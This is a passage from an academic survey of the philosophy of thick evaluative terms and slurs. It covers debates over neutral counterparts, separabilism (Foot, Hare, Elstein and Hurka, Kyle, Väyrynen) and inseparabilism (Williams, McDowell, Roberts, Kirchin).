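Foster collected many similar examples, most of them from Twitter. One person complained that the politician Cory Booker tells dad jokes although he is not a dad, while another was proud that his child found his jokes "actually funny" and not just dad jokes. Other people called a 37-year-old politician a boomer, or told someone born in the baby boom that he wasn't one. Speakers use slurs in the same way. They say that the neutral term applies to someone but the slur doesn't, often to praise an "acceptable" member of the group, and they also apply the slur to people outside the group. In one of Foster's examples, a father uses a slur for lesbians about his bisexual daughter and does not withdraw it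 when his wife reminds him that his daughter also likes men.

According to Foster's overlap thesis, the two words in such a pair apply to many of the same things because speakers associate them with many of the same stereotypes. In ordinary conversation, people ignore the exceptions. If Ann calls *Ghostbusters* a chick flick, Ben may naturally object that it is an action film, not a romantic comedy, even though Ann never mentioned romantic comedies. But Ann can also naturally reply, "Whatever, it's still a chick flick." If she had called it a romantic comedy, replying "Whatever, it's still a romantic comedy" would make no sense. Foster argues that both replies should be equally easy to understand if the two expressions had the same truth-conditional content.

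The overlap thesis also casts doubt on Camp's bet. Two friends who bet on the number of chick flicks in a DVD collection might easily disagree about who had won, and Foster expects bigots to have similar disputes about slurs. Such disputes are plausible when the people betting like to make exceptions. They are less plausible in the burning building example, where nobody would take "26 Ss" to leave out the Ns the speaker approves of.

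A defender of the identity thesis can say that the exceptional uses are not literal. Someone who says "Jack's a girl" because Jack cries a lot doesn't change the extension of "girl". Foster replies that people usually know when they are speaking figuratively. Foster grew up around people who used slurs and says they simply meant what they said. The defender could instead compare the exceptional uses to "He's a novelist, but he's not a *novelist*", which means that he is not a good or typical one. But that sentence needs special stress on the last word, and the speaker will admit if pressed that the man is a novelist. The comparison also doesn't explain why people apply a slur to someone its neutral counterpart doesn't describe.

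A better reply for defenders is that speakers can be wrong about what a word applies to. Many people call spiders insects, for example, though the word does not apply to them. Foster thinks it implausible that the communities that use slurs most would be so confused about them. Yet Foster ends up defending only a weaker thesis, "presupposed overlap", that speakers believe the extensions of S and N largely overlap. That belief could be false, as was the belief that "witch" applied to anyone, so the thesis is compatible with S applying to nobody. It counts against Williamson's claim that competent speakers are in a position to know that S and N are equivalent. But it does not settle what S applies to, so Foster does not claim to have shown that the identity thesis is "decisively false".

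A defender could also say that "romantic comedy" is the wrong counterpart for "chick flick", and that "film aimed at women" might be closer. Foster's argument depends on treating all the pairs alike unless there is a good reason not to, and one reason might be that a word for a religion has much firmer boundaries than a word for a kind of film.

### Missing counterparts

The identity thesis also requires every slur to have a neutral counterpart, and Falbo, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, collects cases where there doesn't seem to be one. "Southerner" is far too broad to replace slurs for poor, uneducated people from the rural American South. Another slur covers Italians, Spaniards and Portuguese, but each of its polite counterparts applies to only some of them. For some insults aimed at women, the nearest description is "promiscuous woman", but Lauren Ashwell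 has argued that "promiscuous" already implies a view about how many sexual partners a woman ought to have.

Some of these gaps are easy to fill. A counterpart can be a phrase, so a defender can use "Italian, Spanish or Portuguese person" for the slur that covers all three. Hornsby claimed only that a neutral word exists or "perfectly well could", which allows a defender to invent one. "Promiscuous" is a more difficult case. Falbo considers the reply that a counterpart only has to be less offensive than the slur, not free of all evaluation. That may be enough for a theory of why slurs offend, but it does not show that anyone can remove the evaluation and keep the extension.

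Falbo also questions whether neutral counterparts help explain why slurs offend. Renée Bolinger holds that a slur offends because the speaker chose it over an available neutral word, which signals that the speaker endorses the slur's associations. Bolinger allows that a forced choice may not signal this, as when a witness in court has to repeat someone's exact words. Falbo grants, for the sake of argument, that every slur has a neutral equivalent, but maintains that in many offensive uses the speaker's choice between the two words explains little or nothing about the offence.

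Damirjian (2021), in *Rethinking Slurs*, gives two further arguments against counterparts. The first is that slurs are very hard to distinguish from "thick" insults for groups, which describe their targets more fully and have no neutral counterpart. "Yuppie" seems to be such an insult, since "young professional" also covers many people whom nobody would call yuppies. The second is that slurs have what she calls referential flexibility, meaning that the group a slur picks out is less stable than the group its supposed counterpart picks out. She supports this with the history of such words and newer evidence of how people use them. A defender of counterparts could answer the historical cases by saying that a slur may have had one counterpart in 1900 and have a different one today. That answer would not work if the same slur picks out different groups in present-day speech, unless the defender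 treats the slur as ambiguous or counts some of those uses as mistakes.

These disagreements affect what happens when an editor or a program that rewrites loaded text changes "The firm hired an S" to "The firm hired an N".

| Account | Is the new sentence true in the same circumstances? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity thesis | Yes | The contempt, but nothing that bears on truth |
| Hom and May | No: the original is always false, but the new sentence is true if the firm hired an N | The false claim that someone deserves condemnation for being an N |
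| Camp | Yes, as far as the classification goes | The speaker's commitment to a derogating perspective |
| Foster | Not necessarily | Some of the stereotypes, and possibly the speaker's view of who counts as an S |
| Falbo and Damirjian, where no counterpart exists | Not necessarily, since any available N may be too broad or too narrow | Part of the description, while a closer substitute may keep some of the evaluation |

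## The view that thick terms combine a description with a separable evaluation

Separabilists hold that we could in principle separate the description in a word like "rude" from the evaluation, even if no language has separate words for them. This idea is older than the labels "thick" and "thin". Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, trace it to Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and other moral philosophers of the early twentieth century, who thought that every moral concept could be reduced to one or two basic ones, such as "good" or "ought", plus some description.

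C. L. Stevenson and R. M. Hare kept this division but took a different view of the basic concepts. They thought that someone who calls a thing good or wrong expresses an attitude for or against it. Stevenson's 1938 essay on "persuasive definitions" suggests one reason to think the two parts can separate. For example, a politician who insists that "true courage" means admitting one's mistakes keeps the praise in "courage" but attaches it to a new description.

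Philosophers who think that evaluations express attitudes have to separate them from descriptions, which express beliefs. But Elstein and Hurka point out that philosophers who think evaluations are beliefs can also separate the two, as Moore did. So accepting separability doesn't commit anyone to a view about what an evaluation is.

### Foot's argument from "rude"

The simplest analysis treats a thick term as a plain description plus an evaluation. On this analysis, a remark is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect and is bad for doing so. The description alone determines which remarks are rude, and the evaluation only condemns them. Elstein and Hurka think this analysis may suit an insult for Germans, which describes a man as German and condemns him for it.

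In 1958 Philippa Foot used the same description of rudeness to attack Hare, who held that no evaluation follows from purely descriptive premises. She thought that nobody could consistently accept that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect and yet deny that it is rude. The premise looks purely descriptive, but we use "rude" to condemn, much as we use "bad". If Foot was right, the meaning of "rude" is enough to let us infer an evaluation from a description.

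Hare replied in 1963 with an inference of the same form about an insult for Germans. If "He is a native of Germany" entailed the sentence that applies the insult to him, and the insult expresses contempt, then anyone who knew he was German would have to despise him. Somebody might object that slurs work differently from words like "rude". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Hare could avoid this objection by using an "objectionable" thick term, one whose associated values we ought to reject. People disagree about which terms these are. Many would include "lewd", an atheist might add "blasphemous", and a free-market enthusiast who sees nothing wrong with selfishness might add "selfish". Philosophers use "objector" for someone who rejects the values associated with a word.

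With "lewd", the argument runs as follows:

- The dance was an overt sexual display.
- So the dance was lewd.
- So the dance was bad in a way.

If both steps are valid, everyone who accepts that the dance was an overt sexual display has to think there was something bad about it. But an objector can accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradicting herself. On Hare's approach, she only has to accept that the dance was lewd in a sense that doesn't condemn it. The same goes for "rude".

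Foot's paper contains a possible answer to this. A person who hates the word "prune" may insist on saying "dried plum", but the thing on her plate is still a prune. Similarly, an objector's refusal to call the dance "lewd" doesn't show that it wasn't lewd.

This defends the step from sexual display to lewdness but not the step from lewdness to badness, and the objector has to reject one of them. She can say that the dance was lewd but not bad, in which case the condemnation is not part of what makes "lewd" true of something. Or she can say that the dance was not lewd, because a sexual display is lewd only if something is bad about it. Separabilists have defended both answers.

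### Descriptions that leave something open

If the evaluation helps determine what counts as lewd, the description can't determine it alone. Separabilists have another reason to want a description that doesn't fully determine what the term applies to. John McDowell argued that nobody could predict how a community will apply a thick term without grasping its evaluative point, but the simplest analysis implies that an outsider who learned the description could.

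Stephan Burton proposed in 1992 that a thick term means "bad (or good) in virtue of some particular instance of" a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to "selfish", where the description is giving priority to oneself over others. Suppose a woman can either take a benefit for herself or give an equal benefit to each of two other people. If she takes it, she puts herself first, but perhaps not selfishly. If seven other people would have gained, the same choice may well be selfish. The description fits both cases, but the act is bad because of the way she put herself first only in the second. The meaning of "selfish" doesn't specify how many people must miss out. Whether the word applies depends on whether the details of the case make the act bad.

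Burton's description is therefore broader than the word, so someone who had learned only the description would call too many acts selfish. It is hard to say which details of a case matter. If we can identify them only because we already know what selfishness is, Burton has not explained the word in terms of anything simpler.

Elstein and Hurka try to avoid this with two patterns of analysis. In one, the description specifies only a general type of property, and the evaluation determines which properties of that type count. Their main example is "distributively just". On their analysis, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has certain features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The word does not specify these features.

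Suppose an egalitarian thinks that a just distribution of happiness is an equal one, while her opponent thinks that people should get happiness in proportion to their merit. On the simplest analysis, they mean different things by "just", so they can disagree about which distributions are good but not about which ones fall under a shared concept of justice. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, they share a concept and disagree about the evaluation, specifically about which features make a distribution good. The description still excludes anything that is not a distribution, such as the act of helping a stranger, even if that act is generous.

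The same pattern can explain disputes about amounts. A strict impartialist might call it selfish to take 10 units of happiness for oneself when somebody else could have had 11. A philosopher who thinks people may favour themselves to some extent would not call that selfish, but she might call it selfish to take 10 when somebody else could have had 1,000. Both are talking about acts that favour the agent's own happiness, but they disagree about when this is wrong.

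Jonathan Dancy objected to an earlier analysis of this kind, Allan Gibbard's account of "lewd". Gibbard had said that the word refers to limits on sexual display but lacks enough descriptive meaning to fix where they lie. Dancy replied that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some word, so there could always be a neutral word that meant only that. Elstein and Hurka agree that the description picks something out, but deny that it picks out exactly the things the thick term applies to. The description in "distributively just", for example, covers all distributions, fair and unfair, and English already has a neutral word for those. Similarly, we can easily separate "expensive" from "watch", but nobody would expect to find a word that ignores price and still applies to all and only the expensive watches.

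Separability doesn't require thick terms to have neutral counterparts. A term has a neutral counterpart only if its description alone determines its extension, and on Elstein and Hurka's analysis, the evaluation also helps determine it.

### Evaluations inside the description

Elstein and Hurka think that virtue words need a further evaluation inside the description. An act is courageous, roughly, if the agent accepts harm or a risk of it for the sake of something good enough to outweigh that harm, and the act is good because of this. The "global" evaluation here is that the act is good, and the "embedded" evaluation is that the goal was worth the harm.

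On this account, the Spartans who held the pass at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation mattered more than the evil of their deaths, while a man who risks his life to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy. To tell these cases apart, we have to compare the value of what is being protected with the value of a life, as well as know the neutral facts about danger and determination. People who make that comparison differently will apply the word "courageous" differently. If a woman gives up her career for a protest that can have no further effect, those who value symbolic acts for themselves may call her courageous, while those who care only about results will call her foolhardy.

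The embedded evaluation also has consequences in situations where the thick term doesn't apply. If Greek civilisation was worth preserving, people had reason to promote it in peacetime too, when nobody needed courage.

Elstein and Hurka use the same idea to answer Hilary Putnam, who thought no separable description could capture "cruel". Putnam considered "causes deep suffering" and raised two counterexamples. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel, and someone who debauches a young person to stop her from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if she never feels any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply to the first that cruelty depends on motive, so the surgeons were cruel only if they wanted the pain or were indifferent to it. To answer the second, they replace "pain" with "some evil", so the loss of a great talent can count, but only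 for people who judge it to be an evil.

"Cowardly" fits this pattern too. Elstein and Hurka describe cowardice as the opposite of courage, so that a coward cares more about the lesser evil to herself than about the greater good. This explains why "done out of more fear than the danger warranted" seemed a better paraphrase than "done out of fear" but was still not neutral. To decide whether the minister's retreat was cowardly, we need to know whether she was afraid and to judge whether the bill was worth losing her seat.

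Elstein and Hurka call these analyses sketches, and they defend separability against only one argument. They also assume that a feature which makes one act good makes any other act with that feature good, which McDowell's followers may not grant. An opponent could accept their analysis of courage but insist that only someone who already understands courage can tell which goals are good in the relevant way. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible because it would allow a person to know that a goal was good enough for courage and for benevolence but have no idea whether it was good enough for integrity. They also think it reverses the explanation. In their view, the stand at Thermopylae was courageous because Greece was worth preserving, not the other way around.

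Brent Kyle has since suggested a different kind of separable analysis, on which a thick term is a thin one with something filled in. "Ready" can mean "ready for work" or "ready to party", depending on the conversation. Similarly, Kyle suggests, "courageous" might mean something like "true to a good cause despite risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many reckless acts also seem to fit this paraphrase.

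Simon Blackburn thinks we need separability to criticise words. In his example, people who call adult women "cute" respond to an infantile, unthreatening manner with admiration, desire or envy. A critic who objects to that response must be able to identify the manner without admiring it. But an inseparabilist might reply that "cute" can imply something general about a person's manner even if its meaning does not divide into parts, and that a critic can deny that such a manner deserves admiration.

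### Where the evaluation sits

People who agree that "lewd" combines a description with a condemnation can still disagree about whether the condemnation affects the truth of sentences that use the word. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "lewd", which simplifies Gibbard's, an act is lewd only if it is wrong. If no sexual display is wrong for going beyond the limits of propriety, then no act is lewd, and everyone who has called something lewd has said something false. Hare also separated the description from the condemnation, but he thought a neutral sentence could express the same proposition as one containing a thick term. On his view, a dance can be lewd even if nothing is bad about it.

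Philosophers have given four main accounts of how thick terms convey evaluation. Kyle (2013), in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, makes the evaluation part of the truth conditions. Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic treat it as a presupposition. Zakkou (2023), in *Conventional Evaluativity*, argues that a thick term's conventional meaning triggers the evaluation, but only as secondary content alongside the sentence's main content. Blackburn and Pekka Väyrynen hold that speakers convey the evaluation by how they use the word, and that it is not part of the word's meaning.

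The table compares what these accounts predict for "Isolde is chaste". It treats Zakkou's trigger as working like the one in "but", which is how Felka and Franzén tentatively read it in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*. It lists Blackburn and Väyrynen separately because they appeal to different mechanisms.

| Account | Does "Isolde isn't chaste" still convey that chastity is good? | Can the speaker add "but that isn't good in any way"? | If chastity is not good in any way, is "Isolde is chaste" true? |
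|---|---|---|---|
| Truth conditions (Kyle) | Not by its meaning, though it may suggest it | No, in most contexts this is a contradiction | No |
| Presupposition (Cepollaro and Stojanovic) | Yes | No | It may be neither true nor false |
| Conventional trigger (Zakkou) | Yes | No | Yes, if the description fits |
| Conversational implicature (Blackburn) | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, if the description fits |
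| Background implication (Väyrynen) | Yes | Not directly, but she can withdraw the praise in less direct ways | Yes, if the description fits |

### Kyle: the evaluation is an entailment

Kyle argues that "Nancy is generous" entails "Nancy is good in a way", much as "Jack is a bachelor" entails "Jack is unmarried". The entailed claim is weak, since Nancy could be good in a way and still be a bad person overall. Kyle's evidence is that "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" sounds redundant, while "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way" sounds contradictory. Each half of the second sentence sounds normal on its own, so the oddity must come from the combination.

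An ordinary conversational implicature would behave differently. "Some students attended" suggests that not all of them did. A speaker can add "but not all" without sounding redundant, or "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting herself.

The odd sentence could sound normal from some speakers, such as Ebenezer Scrooge, who might well tell other people who despise generosity that Nancy is generous and not good in any way. Kyle's explanation is that the meaning of "a way" depends on the context. A clerk at a bus station can truly say that there isn't any way to get from Ithaca to New Haven, meaning by bus, even though a clerk at a petrol station can truly say that there is a way by car. Similarly, people who despise thieves can truly say that a skilled thief isn't good in any way, because being good at theft is not among the ways they have in mind. Scrooge and his friends leave out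 the ways in which generous people are good.

This answer makes Kyle's view harder to refute, because he uses speakers' reactions to decide which contexts make the sentence contradictory and doesn't fully specify those contexts. He also limits his claim to many thick terms, not all. "Max is unorthodox, and he's not bad in any way" sounds fine, and it still does if "good" replaces "bad", so Kyle's argument doesn't apply to "unorthodox".

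Negation is the main problem for Kyle, because people who see nothing good in chastity tend to avoid saying even "Isolde isn't chaste". He replies that negated sentences often suggest more than they mean. "Smith is not happy" normally suggests that Smith is unhappy, and "Isolde isn't chaste" similarly suggests that she is unchaste, a judgment these people also reject. He thinks this may also explain why Oscar Wilde, when asked under cross-examination in 1895 whether he considered a story blasphemous, was reluctant to say no. A denial might have suggested that he found the story somewhat reverent.

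Kyle needs a separate explanation for "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". A speaker who says this suggests that Isolde may be chaste, but on Kyle's view an objector believes that nobody can be. Felka and Franzén prefer a single explanation for all such cases, based on the expectation that speakers will be as informative as they can. If someone thought nobody was lewd, it would be more informative to say so than to say "Mick isn't lewd". A speaker who mentions only Mick therefore suggests that other people are lewd.

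These explanations show that projection does not refute Kyle. Kyle also observes that many people who think premarital sex is wrong still avoid the word "fornicate", so people who are reluctant to use a word don't always reject the values it expresses.

In other examples, a speaker seems to use the word without the evaluation. In one, due to Matti Eklund, a woman says she enjoyed the carnival but it wasn't lewd, and she hopes it will be lewd next year. She clearly isn't condemning lewdness. This is weaker evidence against Kyle than it looks, because she could want a carnival that was bad in some way but more fun overall. "Whether or not Isolde is chaste, her restraint doesn't make her good in any way" is harder for him to explain, because the speaker leaves open whether Isolde is chaste and denies the praise either way. If chastity entailed being good in a way, the speaker should have concluded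 that Isolde was not chaste. Kyle could reply that the speaker is not using "chaste" literally, or that the context leaves out the relevant ways of being good. Väyrynen admits in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject that speakers may not share firm intuitions about such sentences.

### Cepollaro and Stojanovic: the evaluation is a presupposition

On Cepollaro and Stojanovic's account, someone who says "Sarah is generous" asserts roughly that Sarah is willing to give without expecting anything in return, and presupposes that such willingness is good in some way. They apply the same account to slurs, and Cepollaro (2017), in *The semantics and pragmatics of slurs and thick terms*, groups both kinds of word as "hybrid evaluatives". Presuppositions normally survive negation, so the account easily explains why someone who objects to the evaluation in "chaste" avoids saying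 even "Isolde isn't chaste".

Kyle doubts that negated sentences always carry the praise. In his example, Bob says approvingly that Nancy keeps tight control over what she gives, and that she is neither generous nor selfish. Bob does not seem to presuppose that giving freely is good. Yet if Sue answers, "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way", her reply sounds contradictory. So the apparent contradiction does not seem to depend on anyone presupposing the evaluation.

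Felka and Franzén raise two further difficulties. A speaker can normally put a presupposition into an "if" clause, as in "If Paula wasn't invited, Susan will regret it." But "If overt sexual behaviour is bad in some way, then Mick is lewd" sounds wrong. Cepollaro and Stojanovic had replied that some presuppositions also sound wrong in an "if" clause, citing "If John is female, she is popular amongst boys." Felka and Franzén think that sentence is odd only because "John" is a man's name, and they find nothing wrong with "If Carmen is female, she is the only female person in our advisory board."

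Their other difficulty is that "Mick is lewd" still seems to be true or false even if there is nothing bad about overt sexual behaviour. On Strawson's view, a sentence with a false presupposition can be neither. Defenders of the account can reply that not every false presupposition has this effect. But if they say this about "lewd", they give up the idea that the objector should call the sentence neither true nor false.

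Defenders of a presupposition view also have to explain why people call things lewd in front of hearers who will obviously disagree. Speakers normally presuppose only what they expect their hearers to accept, and they don't expect these hearers to accept that sexual display is bad. Väyrynen raises this worry about thick terms, much as Camp did about slurs.

### Zakkou: the evaluation has a conventional trigger

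Zakkou agrees with Kyle that the evaluation comes from the sentence's conventional meaning, and with Väyrynen that it is not the sentence's main content. If "chaste" conveys an evaluation the way "but" conveys a contrast, someone who rejects the evaluation can accept "Isolde is chaste" as true and object only to the wording. Someone who sees no contrast between height and agility can respond the same way to "Shaq is tall but agile".

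The difficulty, Felka and Franzén argue, is that thick terms rarely have a neutral replacement, whereas we can remove the contrast from the sentence about Shaq by replacing "but" with "and". "Generous" has a rough neutral paraphrase, but it is unclear what the neutral description in "noble" or "heroic" would be. Elstein and Hurka can do without neutral counterparts because they let the evaluation help fix the extension. Someone who takes the evaluation out of the truth conditions can't give that answer, because the rest of the meaning then has to fix the extension alone, even if nobody can put it into other words.

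Kyle's redundancy test raises another problem for conventional implicature. "Even" implies that something was unlikely, but "Even Bill passed the test, and he was among the least likely" does not sound redundant. If the praise in "generous" worked the same way, "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" should sound just as natural, but it sounds redundant.

### Blackburn and Väyrynen: the evaluation comes from use

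Blackburn noticed that many thick terms can praise in one setting and blame in another. "Frugal" is usually a compliment, but not for someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. Hare gave a similar example, in which an act was fun precisely because it was cruel. This variation doesn't show that the meaning of a thick term includes neither praise nor blame, because a speaker can use a word to convey the opposite of what it normally means. The word's meaning might also allow different evaluations in different contexts, as Dancy thinks.

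Blackburn occasionally suggests that the evaluation is a conversational implicature. If so, the evaluation should usually disappear when the sentence is negated, and a speaker should be able to withdraw it explicitly. Neither prediction seems right for thick terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it sounds odd to say that taking the last piece of cake is selfish and then deny suggesting that it is bad.

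Väyrynen therefore proposes a different kind of background implication, which, unlike a standard presupposition, does not require the hearer's agreement. Someone who calls a show lewd mainly says that it fits that description and takes for granted that such things tend to be bad. Her hearers pick up the condemnation because they know that people who use "lewd" mostly disapprove of what it describes. This shared knowledge explains why she cannot say "lewd, but not in any way bad" without preparation, although with enough of it she can set the condemnation aside, as in the carnival example. The condemnation survives negation because background information generally does.

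An objector who has to call "Isolde is chaste" true or false can then call it true and make clear that she is not praising Isolde. According to Kyle's *Review of The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty*, Väyrynen thinks this matters because many philosophers have drawn conclusions about facts and values from thick terms, often by assuming that such terms have evaluative meanings. If Väyrynen is right, Foot's inference can take us from a description to the truth of "This remark is rude", but not of "This remark is bad".

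Väyrynen's account also has to explain why the link between thick terms and evaluation is so regular. People often use "athletic" and "chocolatey" as praise, but these words don't seem evaluative the way "generous" does. Väyrynen attributes the difference to social facts about how people use the words. That may be correct, but Kyle's appeal to entailment explains the regularity more directly.

### "I find him generous"

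Felka and Franzén offer new evidence from the verb "find". We can say "I find this dish tasty" but not "I find this dish vegetarian", because "find" in this sense has to introduce something subjective. Following Oswald Ducrot, who studied the French equivalent in 1975, they argue that an evaluation can meet this requirement only if it belongs to the main content of the sentence. "I find the Norwegian teacher nice" is acceptable, but "I find the nice teacher Norwegian" is not, although both contain the same description and evaluation. Since "I find him generous" and "I find Mick lewd" sound natural, Felka and Franzén conclude that the evaluation in thick terms is part of the main content. Slurs sound wrong after "find", so they may work differently.

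Some people accept "I find him tall", which seems to involve no evaluation. The linguist Christopher Kennedy suggests that they hear "tall" as "too tall". "Find" does not work when only measurement is involved, as in "I find him taller than his brother", but "I find him nicer than his brother" is fine.

Felka and Franzén leave open how pragmatic views compare with the alternatives, but the test also seems to count against Väyrynen's view. If "generous" contributed only a neutral description, "I find him generous" should sound as odd as "I find this dish vegetarian". A defender of Väyrynen could reply with Elstein and Hurka's distinction between global and embedded evaluations. Väyrynen's view concerns the global verdict that generous acts are good, and it allows the meaning of a thick term to contain an embedded evaluation, which might make "find" acceptable.

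The same distinction affects what the minister's supporter can say. Suppose Väyrynen is right that the condemnation in "cowardly" comes only from how the word is used, but the word's meaning includes the judgment that the agent gave more weight to a smaller evil to herself than to a greater good. If the supporter thinks the bill was not worth her seat, he can accept that she was afraid but deny that her retreat was cowardly, and mean that the sentence calling it cowardly is false.

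## The view that description and evaluation cannot be separated

Separabilists disagree about where the evaluation in "cruel" belongs, but they all assume that it is distinct from the description. Inseparabilists reject that assumption. They agree that someone who calls a guard cruel both describes and condemns him, but they don't think she does this by combining a neutral description with a separate verdict.

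Bernard Williams describes thick concepts as both guided by the world and action-guiding, which raises the question of how one word can be both. Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, sets out Williams's discussion before criticising the conclusions people draw from it. Hare's easy answer was that the evaluation is attached to the description like a flag. If he was right, we could always invent a second word that applied to the same things without evaluating them.

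Williams saw no reason to believe such a word must be available. How people extend a word to new cases depends on why they want the word. Suppose people want a word for cowardice because they need to know whom they can rely on when something important is at stake. They might apply it both to a soldier who runs away and to a colleague who keeps quiet in a meeting. Someone who didn't understand why they wanted the word might see nothing in common between running away and keeping quiet.

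### McDowell's outsider

Williams credited this point to earlier critics of Hare, and cited John McDowell, whose best-known version of it dates from 1981. McDowell was criticising Hare and J. L. Mackie, who, as he read them, thought that a person who values something responds to a neutral feature of it and adds an attitude of her own. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) quotes at length McDowell's thought experiment about a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who wants to predict how the members will use their word for it. The example depends on the outsider not trying to make sense of the members' admiration for the virtue, rather than on whether he shares it.

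Applied to "cruel", the argument runs as follows:

1. If "cruel" consists of an evaluation plus a neutral description that applies to exactly the cruel things, then an outsider could learn which things are cruel without grasping the evaluative point of the word.
2. No outsider could learn this.
3. So "cruel" does not consist of an evaluation plus such a description.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the outsider has to be able to apply the word correctly to new cases and recognise his own mistakes, so he can't succeed just by memorising examples.

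Suppose an outsider starts with a list of acts that a community calls cruel. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes some examples from Margaret Little: kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. The outsider guesses that "cruel" means "causes pain or distress". But the members don't call a doctor cruel for the pain of a spinal tap, so he changes his rule to "causes distress that does the sufferer no good".

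The outsider then meets a new case, from Simon Kirchin. A parent won't share chocolate with a young child who desperately wants it. At first the outsider's rule seems to work. The refusal may be cruel if the parent is just being greedy, but it can be kind if the parent is worried about the child's teeth. Now suppose the child needs comforting because somebody has just hurt her feelings. It may be kinder to share, and the members might call a refusal cruel even though it would still protect her teeth. The outsider could add an exception for children who are upset, but he would need another if the child were diabetic. Or he could say that a refusal is cruel when comfort matters more than teeth. But to apply that rule he has to weigh comfort against teeth as the members do, which means he has started to grasp the point of their word.

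Hare thought that outsiders could predict how a community will use an evaluative word without sharing the evaluation. Blomberg discusses Hare's example of a "hard-bitten" person who recognises the qualities that other people esteem as kindness but does not esteem them himself. When he meets somebody with slightly different qualities, he can predict that others will esteem her too and call her kind. But McDowell had already allowed that the outsider need not share the community's attitudes. Hare's observer also makes his prediction by working out what other people will esteem, so he seems to understand the point of the word. Williams accepted that an observer can anticipate how people will use a word without sharing their values, as long as he grasps its point in imagination. Blomberg thinks that Williams and McDowell still need to explain how this imaginative grasp differs both from accepting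 the evaluation and from learning a neutral equivalent.

### What the outsider's failure would prove

Even if no outsider could learn "cruel", this would refute only those separabilists who, like Hare, think that a neutral description determines the word's extension. Burton, Elstein and Hurka would not be refuted, because they let the evaluation help determine the extension. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, illustrates the difference with Simon Blackburn's example of people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They might not sneer at the singer Luciano Pavarotti, because they admired him so much in other ways. An outsider who knew exactly who was fat would therefore apply the sneering word to too many people, but this wouldn't show that fatness and contempt are inseparable.

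Roberts argues that McDowell's real conclusion was instead what philosophers call shapelessness. "Cruel" is shapeless if no similarity that we can grasp in non-evaluative terms unites all cruel acts. Variety among the things a word applies to doesn't by itself make the word shapeless. Animals differ enormously in their physical make-up, but being an animal is a non-evaluative similarity.

McDowell reached this idea by considering a principle most moral philosophers accept, that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some neutral way. If one remark is cruel and another isn't, there must be some other difference between them, perhaps in the tone or in who was listening. But it doesn't follow that all cruel remarks have a neutral feature in common. McDowell thought that coining a neutral word for the cruel things wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because people might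 be able to learn the word only by first learning "cruel".

Roberts supports this reading with two facts about McDowell's paper. First, McDowell never distinguished thick words from thin ones, and his remarks apply to "good" as much as to "cruel". Since "good" has no descriptive part to split off, he can't have been asking whether a word's content divides into parts. Second, he meant his argument to work against Mackie, who thought that a neutral classification underlies every evaluative word but is not part of its meaning. People used the word "water" long before anyone discovered that water is H2O. Shapelessness also rules out a similar undiscovered neutral feature shared by all cruel acts.

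If "cruel" is shapeless, that would explain why an outsider would fail, since there would be no neutral pattern for him to find. But this supports shapelessness only if we already agree that he would fail. Roberts says there is no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness, and McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. An obvious objection is that a complete list of cruel acts, each described in neutral terms, would pick out exactly the acts that the word applies to. Inseparabilists have to say that being on such a list is not a genuine property that cruel acts share, and Roberts accepts that they need a theory of properties to support this.

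Roberts also considers four ways a separabilist might analyse "tactful". The table shows which would fail if no outsider could learn the word, and which would fail if the word were shapeless.

| Analysis of "tactful" | Does it fail if no outsider could learn the word? | Does it fail if the word is shapeless? |
|---|---|---|
| The act fits a specific neutral description, and anything that fits it is good for that reason (Hare) | Yes | Yes |
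| The act fits a specific neutral description and is good for that reason, but other acts that fit it may not be, and no rule captures which (roughly Blackburn) | No | No |
| The act has features of some general neutral type, and these make anything that has them good (Elstein and Hurka) | No | Yes |
| The act has features of some general neutral type that make it good, but these features follow no neutral pattern from case to case | No | No |

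Two of these analyses are therefore compatible with shapelessness, so inseparabilists have to say more. Roberts thinks they should deny that tactful acts must share any specific neutral feature, even one that isn't enough to make an act tactful. This is plausible, because it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, to stay and draw attention to oneself, or even to rudely interrupt someone who is about to embarrass himself. Inseparabilists must also deny that the evaluation in "tactful" is just the evaluation in "good".

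### Evaluating without "good" or "bad"

Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, defends a view of this kind. Hearing that Maddy is wicked tells us more about how she treats people than hearing that she is bad. Kirchin holds that "wicked" is as purely evaluative as "bad" but more specific, whereas a separabilist would say that it adds description to the evaluation in "bad". He prefers to call the evaluative and descriptive sides of a thick concept "aspects", because "elements" suggests separate pieces. He also thinks a word such as "macabre" or "grotesque" can be evaluative even when the speaker is neither praising nor criticising anything.

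The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Dancy's explanation of what makes such words evaluative. He thinks it misleading even to talk of thick concepts "combining" description and evaluation. Water matters to someone's decisions only because of something else, such as her thirst, but on Dancy's account we don't need a further fact of this kind to explain why courage matters. Understanding an evaluative concept requires knowing what sorts of practical difference it can make, and these may vary. Rudeness, for example, is usually inappropriate, but sometimes it makes no difference and sometimes the situation calls for it.

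Dancy's account has difficulty with words like "lewd", since people who reject the values behind them may deny that lewdness matters at all. It also conflicts with Williams's own view that a person has a reason to act only if the act is suitably connected to her motivations. On that view, if someone doesn't care about courage, it may matter no more to her than water does.

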